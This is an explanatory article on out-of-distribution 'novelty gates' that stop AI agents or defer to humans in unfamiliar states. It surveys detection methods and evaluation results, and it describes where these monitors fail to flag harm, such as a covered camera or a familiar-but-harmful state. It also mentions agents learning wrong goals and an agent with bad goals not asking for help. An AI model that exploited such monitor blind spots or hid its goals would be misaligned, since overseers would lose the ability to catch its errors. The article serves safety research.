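# Blocking an AI agent's actions in unfamiliar states, and the tension with wanted generalization

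## What a novelty gate is, and why it conflicts with generalization

A novelty gate is a check that blocks an AI agent's chosen action when the situation looks too unlike the agent's training data. The agent instead stops, falls back on a simple safe behaviour, or asks a person for help. Engineers add these gates because learned systems can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. But people want capable agents largely because they can cope with new situations, so a gate that blocks everything unfamiliar also blocks much of the useful work.

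The research behind these gates goes by several names, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection. Yang, Zhou and colleagues date the last term to 2017 in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

### States, policies and distribution shift

At each step, an agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For a robot, this might be a camera image and the positions of its joints; for a language model that operates software, it might be the conversation so far and the output of the last command. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, write it as a function π: S → A, from the set of states to the set of actions. In modern agents, the policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes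 from training rather than hand-written instructions.

The training distribution is the source of the training situations, and it determines how often each kind appears. For example, kitchens at noon might be common, dark kitchens rare and burning kitchens absent. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training data, and in-distribution if it comes from the same source. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that researchers have no agreed definition of what makes data OOD and often leave the definition implicit.

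Two kinds of shift matter here. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between an input and its right answer, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be classified as pedestrians. In semantic shift, something of a new kind appears, such as an object that belongs to none of the categories in the training data. For agents that learn by trial and error, their review also includes changes in how the world responds, such as a different coefficient of friction on a car's tyres.

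Yang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model generalizes, and semantic shift to test whether a detector raises an alarm. The field therefore expects the same system to carry on as usual when it is dark (a covariate shift) and to stop when it meets an unknown object (a semantic shift).

### The gate as a loop

A gate runs through the same steps each time the agent is about to act:

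1. The agent observes the current state, x.
2. A detector computes a novelty score, g(x), a number meant to be higher the less x resembles the training data.
3. The gate compares g(x) with a threshold, γ, which the engineers chose beforehand.
4. If g(x) is at or below γ, the policy's action goes through. If it is above γ, the agent defers: it stops, switches to a fallback or calls for help.

The loop then repeats for the next state. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines the detector in this form for image classifiers. One of the simplest scores in the paper is the probability the classifier gives its top answer. For example, an input might count as familiar if that probability is 97% and as novel if it is only 40%.

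*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives an example of such a gate in a case study of environmental AI, where a model may encounter a river unlike those in its training data. The gate scores each input by its squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input lies from the training data, taking account of how the features vary together. The threshold is the value that 95% of the training examples fall below. Above it, the system treats the risk of a mistake as at least one half, even if its own estimate is lower. If the human reviewer is always right, the case then goes to review whenever a mistake would cost more than twice as much as a review. Because one in twenty training examples lies above the threshold, the gate will also stop some ordinary cases.

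### The coffee robot and the vase

Plaut makes the clearest argument for such a gate in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on counters that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is a vase on the counter, and the quickest movement towards the mug would knock the vase over. Should the robot make that movement?

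The robot's training data do not show whether breaking a vase is bad. Suppose its reward is one point per cup of coffee minus c points per broken vase. Breaking a vase is bad if c is positive, neutral if c is zero, and good if c is negative. No training run contained a vase, so the second term was always zero and every value of c fits the data equally well. More runs on clear counters would not help, and neither would a better learning method, because the data would still contain no information about c. In such cases, an agent can learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. In the video game CoinRun, one agent ran past a coin that had been moved and went to the wall where coins had always been during training.

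Most people would leave the vase alone because they know things about vases and their owners that the robot was never told. The robot may be able to infer some of that knowledge from its surroundings, as *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed in small simulated rooms. Its premise is that an intact vase in a room where someone has been walking is evidence that the person took care not to break it. The algorithm uses the person's possible earlier actions to infer which preferences would explain the room's current state, then adds those preferences to the robot's instructions. The simulated robot walked around a vase that it had not been told to avoid.

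In another room, the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, so its survival revealed nothing about what the person wanted, and the robot broke it. The method also needed hand-coded features and a known model of how the room worked, assumptions that Shah and colleagues call unrealistic. Still, the ambiguity is less complete than the coffee example suggests, at least for an agent that can reason about its surroundings. Some ambiguity remains, and the information that reduced it came from outside the training data, which is Plaut's point.

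### Familiar does not mean acceptable

Whether a state is familiar and whether the agent's intended action in it is acceptable are separate questions. The coffee robot can meet all four combinations:

| | Intended action acceptable | Intended action harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | A clear counter with the mug in its usual place. The robot makes coffee. | A type of cup that appeared in training but that the robot never learned to grip. The robot drops it. |
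| Novel state | A counter in a new colour. The usual movements still work. | A vase in the way that its owner wants to keep. The robot knocks it over. |

The rest of this discussion calls the two cases in the bottom row benign novelty (the new colour) and harmful novelty (the vase). A novelty score can at best separate the top row from the bottom row. Safety depends on the column, which is closer to model scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct.

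Familiar but harmful cases are easy to overlook. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic-sign detector that fails to learn one sign because its developers tuned training for the best overall score, which leaves a gap in the inputs the model is supposed to handle. Sinha and colleagues add that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the distribution has not shifted. Sometimes the right answer also changes while the inputs look the same. The river case study lists this among the things its gate does not cover, and calls the gate "a conditional fail-safe, not a robustness guarantee". No choice of threshold fixes this, because nothing about the input is unusual.

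AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), one of three measures that recur in work on these gates, is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random familiar one. It does not depend on where the threshold is set. If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs score 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six possible familiar-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

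The other two measures describe a gate with its threshold in place. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the gate catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable states that it blocks. (Published figures need some care here. Yang and colleagues, for instance, count normal inputs as the "positives", so a false positive in their sense is an anomaly that slipped through.)

Consider an invented set of 100 states for the coffee robot, of which 60 are familiar and 40 are novel. The robot's action would be harmful in 2 of the familiar states and 8 of the novel ones. A gate with a perfect novelty detector (an AUROC of 1) blocks all 40 novel states. It catches 8 of the 10 harmful cases, a recall of 80%, but also blocks 32 of the 90 acceptable states, a false alarm rate of about 36%. These errors come from using novelty as a stand-in for harm, so improving the novelty detector cannot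 reduce them.

### The case for gating

Plaut argues that developers are unlikely to release a system they saw misbehave in training, so if it misbehaves later, a likely reason is that something changed. The agenda's real examples include neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays but did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. They also include a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, according to US accident investigators, partly because it could not identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats such changes as routine once models leave curated benchmarks, since no finite training set contains every combination of weather and traffic.

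Developers have other options, each with limits. Broader training helps, but an agent in the open world will eventually meet a situation that did not exist when its training ended. Developers could also hope for a system that always generalizes correctly, but an agent trained on data with vases added may still mishandle the next unexpected object. People could watch every action, but there are too few of them, and they may react too slowly to stop an action in time. A second AI system could do the watching, but it can misgeneralize as well.

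Plaut therefore proposes that the agent should recognize when it is uncertain or out-of-distribution and ask for supervision, acting cautiously until help arrives. One person might then supervise many agents. This could still fail if there are too many agents per person, and Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision. A more serious objection is that an agent with bad goals would not ask for help. Plaut accepts this and presents the approach as part of training, rather than as a way to catch hostile agents after release. The training is meant to produce agents that are unsure of their true objective and so have a reason to ask. The agenda also excludes harms from interactions between individually safe agents, most privacy problems, and any fault already present in training.

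The argument is persuasive for ambiguous states, where the training data do not determine the right action and the agent needs more information to choose it. It is a weaker argument for gating on novelty, because it does not show that ambiguous states make up a large share of unfamiliar ones, or that a score can identify them.

### The case against gating

Most unfamiliar states may well be harmless. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift, noted that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argued that alarms should therefore distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and that classifying a shift as covariate or another type does not settle which it is. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested models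 that make predictions from tables of data on 14 datasets, and classed seven of the shifts as benign because accuracy barely fell. That share of one half reflects their selection and does not estimate how common benign shifts are in general, but an alarm that responded to any change in the inputs would have been needless in all seven cases.

Agents show the same split. The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) let language models control a simulated humanoid in scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts, after five practice runs per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, yet across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher only five dishes ended up in the rack. The rooms were new in both tasks. What differed was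 whether the models had the skill, and a score for how strange the room looked would have missed that. (Most of these failures were unfinished chores rather than accidents, so they say more about competence than about danger.)

Some tests deliberately put an agent in unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a set of new turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning between requests. A strict novelty gate would have stopped it at the first screen. However, a wrong move in these games wastes little more than a move and damages no one's property. The result shows that a capable agent can learn its way through a new situation, but not that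 it should be free to experiment where a mistake is permanent.

According to *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), an agent that uses software tools must distinguish anomalies that call for a change of plan from failures that call for refusing the task. Because both can be equally unexpected, a gate that defers on every surprise guards against the failures but also stops the agent when it only needs to change its plan.

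There is also a cost inside the model. Many detectors work by training a classifier to be unsure about examples of unknown things, and Zhang and colleagues found that this uncertainty spreads to familiar things that merely look a little different. With some leading methods, accuracy dropped by about 15% under slight noise. They call this the sensitive-robust dilemma and prove a version of it for detectors that rely on the classifier's top probability. In slightly simplified notation:

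error on harmlessly shifted inputs ≥ C − √2 · E[(L − log K)^½] − 2d

Here L is the detection loss on unknown things, K is the number of classes, d measures how differently models can behave on the two kinds of unfamiliar input, and C is a constant. L reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all classes. As training pushes L towards that minimum, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lowest possible error rises. The bound is informative only when d is small. Zhang and colleagues think a small d is realistic because some unknown things closely resemble known ones.

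To avoid this conflict, they propose a training method that tracks different sources of uncertainty separately, and they report top detection results on standard benchmarks with no loss of accuracy on shifted inputs. Building the gate as a separate detector also avoids the conflict, because the policy's weights don't change. This conflict therefore looks avoidable. The one in the table is harder, because even a detector that ignores new lighting and responds only to new kinds of object will treat a vase in the robot's path the same way as a fruit bowl at the back of the counter.

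## How novelty is measured as distance from the training data

The distance between two raw images is a poor measure of novelty. Moving the coffee robot's camera by a centimetre changes nearly every pixel in its picture, although the counter is the same. Engineers therefore usually use a neural network to condense the image into a shorter list of numbers, then measure how far that list is from the lists the network produced for the training data.

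### From an input to a score

Suppose the robot recognizes objects with a network trained to label mugs, spoons and kettles. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The list that enters the last layer is the feature vector, z, which often has hundreds of entries or more.

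A distance score then takes three steps:

1. Before release, engineers run the training examples through the network and store either their feature vectors or a summary of them.
2. In use, the network turns a new input, x, into its feature vector, z.
3. A formula measures how far z lies from the stored data. The result is the novelty score, g(x), which goes to the gate.

(Many papers flip the sign, so that a high score means familiar.)

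None of these steps changes the network, so they can be used on models that are impractical to retrain. Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that the best results often come from models pretrained on very large datasets, some of them private, and that retraining such models is usually not feasible.

The network limits what any formula can detect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, so a network trained to tell cars from trucks may have no features that distinguish a dog from either. If the robot's network gives a vase nearly the same features as a mug, the vase will be rated as familiar by every score computed from those features.

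### Mahalanobis distance

A change of 2 may be routine in one feature and unheard of in another. Mahalanobis distance, the score in the river example, allows for this by measuring each difference in units of the variation in the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the features of neural networks. The calculation needs the average feature vector of each class, μ_c, and one covariance matrix, S, which records how the features vary, alone and together, around their class averages:

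S = (1/N) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the class of training example i

D_c(x)² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

g(x) = the smallest D_c(x)² over all classes c

N is the number of training examples. All classes share the matrix S, which is computed from their pooled data. With 1,024 features, S has about 525,000 separate entries, far too many to estimate well from the examples of a single class.

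When the features vary independently, the formula reduces to something simpler: square the difference in each feature, divide by that feature's variance, and add up the results. Take a single class with its mean at (0, 0) and variances of 9 and 0.25, which correspond to standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Let the first number encode the distance to an obstacle, which varied a lot in training, and the second encode the lighting, which hardly varied. Two new inputs then score as follows:

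| Input | What changed | Euclidean (straight-line) distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | Distance to the obstacle | 6 | √(36/9) = 2 |
| (0, 2) | Lighting | 2 | √(4/0.25) = 4 |

The change in lighting is a third as large as the change in obstacle distance but gets twice the score. If the training features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of them lie within a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.45. A gate with that threshold would stop the robot when the lighting changes but let it continue towards the obstacle.

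The formula works as intended here, since the lighting change is the rarer one. But it does not account for what happens if the robot hits the obstacle. Multiplying the first feature by ten throughout would not help, because its variance would grow by a factor of a hundred and cancel the change.

### When the features do not fit the formula

The formula models each class as a Gaussian cloud of points, with the same shape for every class. Under that model, the logarithm of the probability density at z equals −½ times the squared distance, plus a constant. Lee and colleagues justify the model by pointing out that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to probabilities of the same form as those a softmax layer produces, but a network can have a softmax layer without having Gaussian features.

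Many networks' features do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Müller and Hein examined SwinV2-B, an image model with 1,024 features. Gaussian feature vectors with that many dimensions should all have nearly the same length, but the model's vectors varied widely in length, both within and between classes. This variation distorted the novelty score, so long vectors tended to look novel and short ones familiar, whether or not the image was of a known kind. An entirely black image often activates the network weakly and so produces a short feature vector, which helps explain why simple synthetic images sometimes pass as familiar. A robot might therefore fail to raise an alarm when its camera is covered.

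The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only the direction counts. This brought the features of SwinV2-B closer to the Gaussian model and improved detection fairly consistently across 44 image models. *MahaVar* (2026) adds information from the distances to all the class means to this normalized version. These distances dip sharply at the nearest class, and the shape of the dip helps separate familiar inputs from new ones.

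### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A different problem arises when the new inputs resemble the old ones. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then split the Mahalanobis distance into a sum over directions, each contributing its squared difference divided by its variance. The new images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variation. Old and new images had about the same average distance in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these that their sum obscured the difference in the first 120.

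Ren and colleagues therefore fit a second Gaussian to all the training data at once, ignoring the classes, and subtract the distance to it:

RD_c(x) = D_c(x)² − D₀(x)²

g(x) = the smallest RD_c(x) over all classes c

D₀ is the Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean, using the overall covariance. Directions in which the classes do not differ contribute almost equally to both terms, so their contributions mostly cancel. In this experiment, subtracting D₀ raised the AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.81.

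Suppose mugs average (−5, 0) and kettles (5, 0), in equal numbers, with a variance of 1 in each direction within each class. The second coordinate encodes lighting. A kettle in strange light lands at (5, 4), so its squared distance from the kettle mean is 16, enough to trigger an alarm under most thresholds. The overall Gaussian has its mean at (0, 0) and variances of 26 and 1, which gives D₀² = 25/26 + 16, or about 17. Subtracting this from 16 gives a relative score of about −1, the same as for a kettle at the class mean. An object at (0, 0), halfway between the two class means, has a relative score of 25.

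So the relative score changes with the odd object but not with the lighting, which is an improvement if the lighting is harmless. But if the second number encoded the distance to an obstacle, the subtraction would hide that too. The method also needs more than one class, because with only one the two Gaussians are identical and every input scores zero. This is a problem for agents, because the states in their training data usually have no class labels.

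### Distance to the nearest training examples

Measuring distance from a class average can mislead even when the features are well scaled. If the robot saw mugs only from the side and from above, their features may form two separate clumps, with the class mean in the empty space between them. Mahalanobis distance is smallest at the mean, so an input there would be rated the most familiar even though no training example is near it.

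Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid the problem by comparing a new input with individual training examples. They scale all feature vectors to length 1, sort the training examples by their distance from the new input, and take the distance to the k-th nearest:

g(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The method assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. Sun and colleagues tested whether the features in their own network were Gaussian, and the features failed the test. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes obtaining a cut-off from the same data by computing this distance for every reference example and sorting the results from smallest to largest. With 1,000 examples and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th value.

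If k is 1, a single stray or mislabelled training example makes its whole neighbourhood look familiar. If k is 50, the value that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a situation with only 20 training examples will look novel, because its 50th neighbour belongs to some other situation. The method must store a feature vector for every training example, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one matrix. Fast approximate search keeps the method practical even for very large collections.

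### Learned boundaries and prediction errors

Another approach draws a boundary around the training data and treats everything outside it as novel. In *Support Vector Data Description* (SVDD), Tax and Duin (2004) look for the smallest sphere that encloses the training examples, though the method can leave a few outliers outside so that they don't enlarge the sphere.

In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) train a neural network to learn features that place normal examples near a fixed centre. A new input's novelty score is the squared distance between its feature vector and that centre. This needs no class labels, but the network can learn to send every input to the centre, so that the sphere around the normal examples shrinks to a point and nothing looks novel. Ruff and colleagues prevent some forms of this collapse by fixing the centre in advance and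 removing the constant terms from the network's layers. Even a sphere that has not collapsed can fit the data poorly, because it may contain large regions with no training data (*Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, 2023).

Random network distillation scores novelty without computing any distance between inputs. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed, on the situations the agent has encountered. The trained network learns to match the outputs in those situations but tends to match them badly elsewhere, so the size of its error works as a novelty score.

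In a small test with handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the second network mostly on zeros and added varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit was smaller when it had trained on more of them. In principle, a powerful enough training method could make the second network copy the random one perfectly, and the error would then vanish on every input, but this did not happen with ordinary training.

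Burda and colleagues used the error to encourage exploration, rewarding the agent for reaching states where it was high. With no other reward, the agent found more than half the rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that is notoriously hard to explore. A gate can use the same error for the opposite purpose, to block the agent's actions in unfamiliar states.

### Scores that do not measure distance

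The simplest alternative is the classifier's top probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed as a starting point. It needs no extra computation, but softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4 and 1 give the top class a probability of about 95%, and so do logits of 1 and −2, although the second input matches both classes less well. Li and colleagues say the score measures uncertainty about which known label to choose. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may give a high score to an aeroplane that shares some feature with one of them, and a low score to a blurry image of an ordinary cat.

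Ensemble disagreement helps with the blurry cat. Engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ. If five networks all give a 50% chance of a cat, their agreement suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If some give 95% and others 5%, the average may still be 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Researchers call uncertainty from missing data epistemic, which is the kind a gate needs to measure, and uncertainty from real ambiguity or chance aleatoric. However, the networks share their training data and usually their design, so they can all be confidently wrong about the same aeroplane, and each extra network requires more computation.

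Likelihood scores come from generative models, which learn to assign a probability to the input itself. The novelty score is the negative logarithm of that probability. For text, the usual form is perplexity: average the negative logarithm over all tokens (words or pieces of words) and take the exponential, so that a text in which every token had a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Less predictable text scores higher. This looks like the most direct measure of novelty, yet Li and colleagues recall that generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to OOD inputs than to familiar ones. High dimensions make this less strange than it sounds. In a Gaussian with 1,000 independent features, the most likely point is the mean, but a typical sample lies about 32 standard deviations away from it. An input at the mean would get the best possible score and still look like nothing in the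 training data. (Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness.)

### When the state looks normal but the dynamics have changed

All these scores evaluate one input at a time, but an agent's actions link one input to the next. Suppose each push in training moved a mug 2 cm along a counter, but the counter has since been polished and the same push now moves the mug 5 cm. The robot has seen mugs in both places before, so the images before and after the push each look familiar. Only the combination of position, push and result is new. A score that takes only the current state as input cannot detect the change.

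*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. In environment-based OOD execution, the states and actions are familiar, but the transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state, has changed.

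To detect the second case, a gate can score the whole transition from s to s′, for example by training a model to predict the next state and using its error as the score. For the mug, that error would be 3 cm. The gate has to compare this error with ordinary variation. If pushes normally vary by half a centimetre, 3 cm is six standard deviations and very suspicious, but if they normally vary by 3 cm, it is unremarkable. Without that correction, the score is high wherever the world is unpredictable. Burda and colleagues describe the same problem in exploration, where an agent rewarded for prediction errors stays in front of a television showing static.

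Prashant and colleagues take a slightly different route and measure how well a network can rebuild the transition:

1. While the trained agent operates in its training environment, they train five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a short code and then reconstructs it, with the current state as additional information.
2. They run the agent for more steps in the same environment, record all the reconstruction errors and sort them.
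3. In use, each autoencoder reconstructs the newest state. The detector raises an alarm only if all five errors reach a cut-off taken from the sorted list.

The autoencoders reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly, so the reconstruction error is high for both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics. They do not take the action as a separate input because the policy is fixed and the current state determines what the agent does, so a new policy would need a new detector.

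The method sets its cut-off at the fifth percentile of the errors on familiar transitions in order to guarantee that it catches 95% of OOD transitions. About 95% of the errors on familiar transitions also lie above that cut-off. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate, and they use several autoencoders partly to reduce it. The guarantee in the title also depends on new transitions producing errors at least as large as familiar ones, which data from familiar transitions cannot establish.

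### The gap between a world model and the world

Some agents already contain a world model, which predicts what will happen next and lets the agent practise on imagined sequences. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) reuse this model to detect novelty. Their main experiments use DreamerV2, which keeps a running summary of the history, h, and represents each image, x, by a compact code, z. The model predicts z from h alone before the image arrives, then again from h and x together. In a familiar world, the image should change the prediction very little.

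The size of the change is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and never negative. Instead of comparing it with a number chosen by hand, Zollicoffer and colleagues compare it with two other divergences from the same model. An observation counts as normal as long as

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

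where h₀ is an empty history. The left side is the surprise, meaning how much the image changed the prediction. The first term on the right measures how far off the model would be with neither history nor image, and the second how far off it would be with the image alone. Their difference shows how much the image helps by itself.

In an example with invented values, the surprise on a familiar step is 0.5 and the right side is 5 − 1 = 4. The step passes because 0.5 is below 4. Then a patch of lava appears where there was always floor. The surprise jumps to 6, and the model also interprets the image alone less well, so the right side falls to 5 − 3 = 2 and the detector raises an alarm. If the right side drops below zero, an alarm is certain because the left side cannot be negative.

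Without an adjustable threshold, engineers do not have to guess a setting before they know what novelties to expect, but they also lose a simple way to make the gate stricter or more lenient. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a version with an adjustable threshold, which decodes both predictions into images and averages the difference between their pixels. It usually did worse, probably because pixel differences do not track what matters in a scene. A slight change of brightness across the whole picture can raise the average more than a small patch of lava does.

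A world model also learns only from what the agent observes. In one small grid world, an agent trained to cross a map from left to right never needed to turn around, so it hardly ever saw the back of an open door. When Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal to test the detector, it usually flagged the view of that door from the far side first, even though the door had been there throughout training. After they trained the agent from both sides of the map, detection accuracy in this test rose from 49% to 91%. Novelty in this sense depends on the agent's habits as much as on the environment, and an agent that becomes efficient early may leave more of its surroundings unfamiliar.

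### Scoring a sequence of steps

Some faults are too small to show in any single transition. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens. The smudge shifts every reading in a similar way, but each reading may still fall within the normal range. The smudge can be detected because its errors are related from one step to the next, whereas ordinary sensor noise varies randomly.

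Their detector, DEXTER, therefore analyzes the last ten steps together. For each dimension of the state, it computes statistics such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these statistics to an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the data at random points. Unusual data end up alone after fewer splits than ordinary data, so the number of splits is used as the novelty score.

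An extended version adds up small signs of trouble over time. With A_t as the score at step t and Ā as the average score on familiar data, it keeps a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + A_t − Ā)

Suppose the average score is 1, single scores often vary between 0.5 and 1.5, and the alarm sounds when the running total of differences from the average passes 2. A smudge that raises every score to 1.3 would never trip a threshold of 1.5 on single scores, but it adds 0.3 to the total at each step, so the total passes 2 on the seventh. Ordinary fluctuations mostly cancel out. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of low scores cannot make it negative and delay a later alarm.

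A one-step transition score can be computed only after the agent has acted. If a push sends a mug sliding, the score can block the next push but not that one. A score over many steps usually needs more evidence, which takes longer to collect. In the standard tests that Nasvytis and colleagues ran, a one-step prediction model was generally better at detecting severe disturbances and DEXTER was generally better at detecting minor ones. They suggest using the two together.

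## How well the scores separate new inputs from familiar ones

Most tests of novelty scores use image classifiers. Typically, the classifier is a network trained on ImageNet-1k, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers compute a novelty score for each image in two groups and check how well the scores separate the groups. One group is ImageNet photographs left out of training. The other comes from elsewhere and shows none of the 1,000 classes. Common choices for the second group are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and ImageNet-OOD (objects from a larger version of ImageNet).

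Besides the AUROC, papers often report the share of new images that pass as familiar when the threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones. This is called FPR@95 and is easier to think of as a miss rate. At a miss rate of 30%, a gate that wrongly stops one in twenty familiar images lets through three in ten new ones.

The results vary a lot. Müller and Hein measured Mahalanobis distance on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of new images. The average miss rate was 42.5%, or 34.9% after they scaled the feature vectors to length 1, and the best network's rate was 17.7%. A network's ImageNet accuracy predicted its miss rate poorly. On one of the sets, without the scaling, a network with 87.1% accuracy missed 58.2% of the new images, while one with 84.5% accuracy missed 31.3%.

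Li and colleagues argue that the scores are unreliable because they measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures how unusual an input's features are to one particular network, and a confidence score measures doubt among the known labels. An input from a different source can have ordinary features and clearly match a known label. The conference version of their work, the position paper *Position* (2025), claims that no better formula will fix the problem as long as the classifier has learned only from familiar classes.

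### New objects with familiar features

In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a small network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of test photographs from those classes. They then tested it on photographs of dogs, which it had not been trained to distinguish from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

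A network with only three classes is easy to fault, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes: two ResNets, which are an older design, and two vision transformers. For each network and each of the three sets of new images named above, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that uses the network's features and labelled examples to separate new images from familiar ones. Engineers building a real gate would not have examples of the novelty in advance. On the harder sets, even the oracle confused some new images with familiar ones. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error, meaning that no score computed from those features could remove it.

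"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a linear classifier's flat boundary cannot, and a different network would have different features. But the oracle was trained on examples of the exact novelty it was tested on, so a gate without those examples is unlikely to do much better on the same features.

### The useful directions change with the novelty

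Even when the features of new and familiar inputs differ, they may differ in only a few directions. Suppose a new object is three standard deviations from the familiar ones in one direction and typical in all the others. That adds 9 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. If the features are Gaussian and there are 32 independent directions, the squared distances of familiar objects have a standard deviation of 8, so an extra 9 is noticeable. With 1,000 directions, the standard deviation is about 45, so an extra 9 is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

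Li and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the directions along which the features of familiar and new images, taken together, varied most. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the distance score and the oracle.

However, choosing the directions required the new images, and the choice did not carry over to other kinds of novelty. In one transformer, the top 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs only familiar data, gave the transformers little or no improvement.

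A fixed rule about which directions to keep would not work either. Ren and colleagues found the signal in the 120 directions with the most variation, but Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, report that which directions help depends on the network. Some networks needed only a few directions, others needed most of them, and one transformer did best using mainly the directions with the least variation.

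Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested the same problem from another angle. Some detectors learn from examples of new images, and researchers usually check them on other images from the same dataset. A detector can pass that check by learning to recognize the dataset. Lee and Kang therefore trained detectors on several sets of new images and tested them on a set that the detectors had never seen. They compared the results with the usual check and with a distance-based score that needs no examples of novelty. For a linear detector that used all the features, the average AUROCs were:

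| Familiar images | Usual check | Unseen dataset | Score without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On ImageNet, what the detector learned about novelty helped a little on the unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the detector did worse than the score that involved no training on new images. A robotics team that tuned its gate on pictures of pets could have the same problem when the robot encounters a vase.

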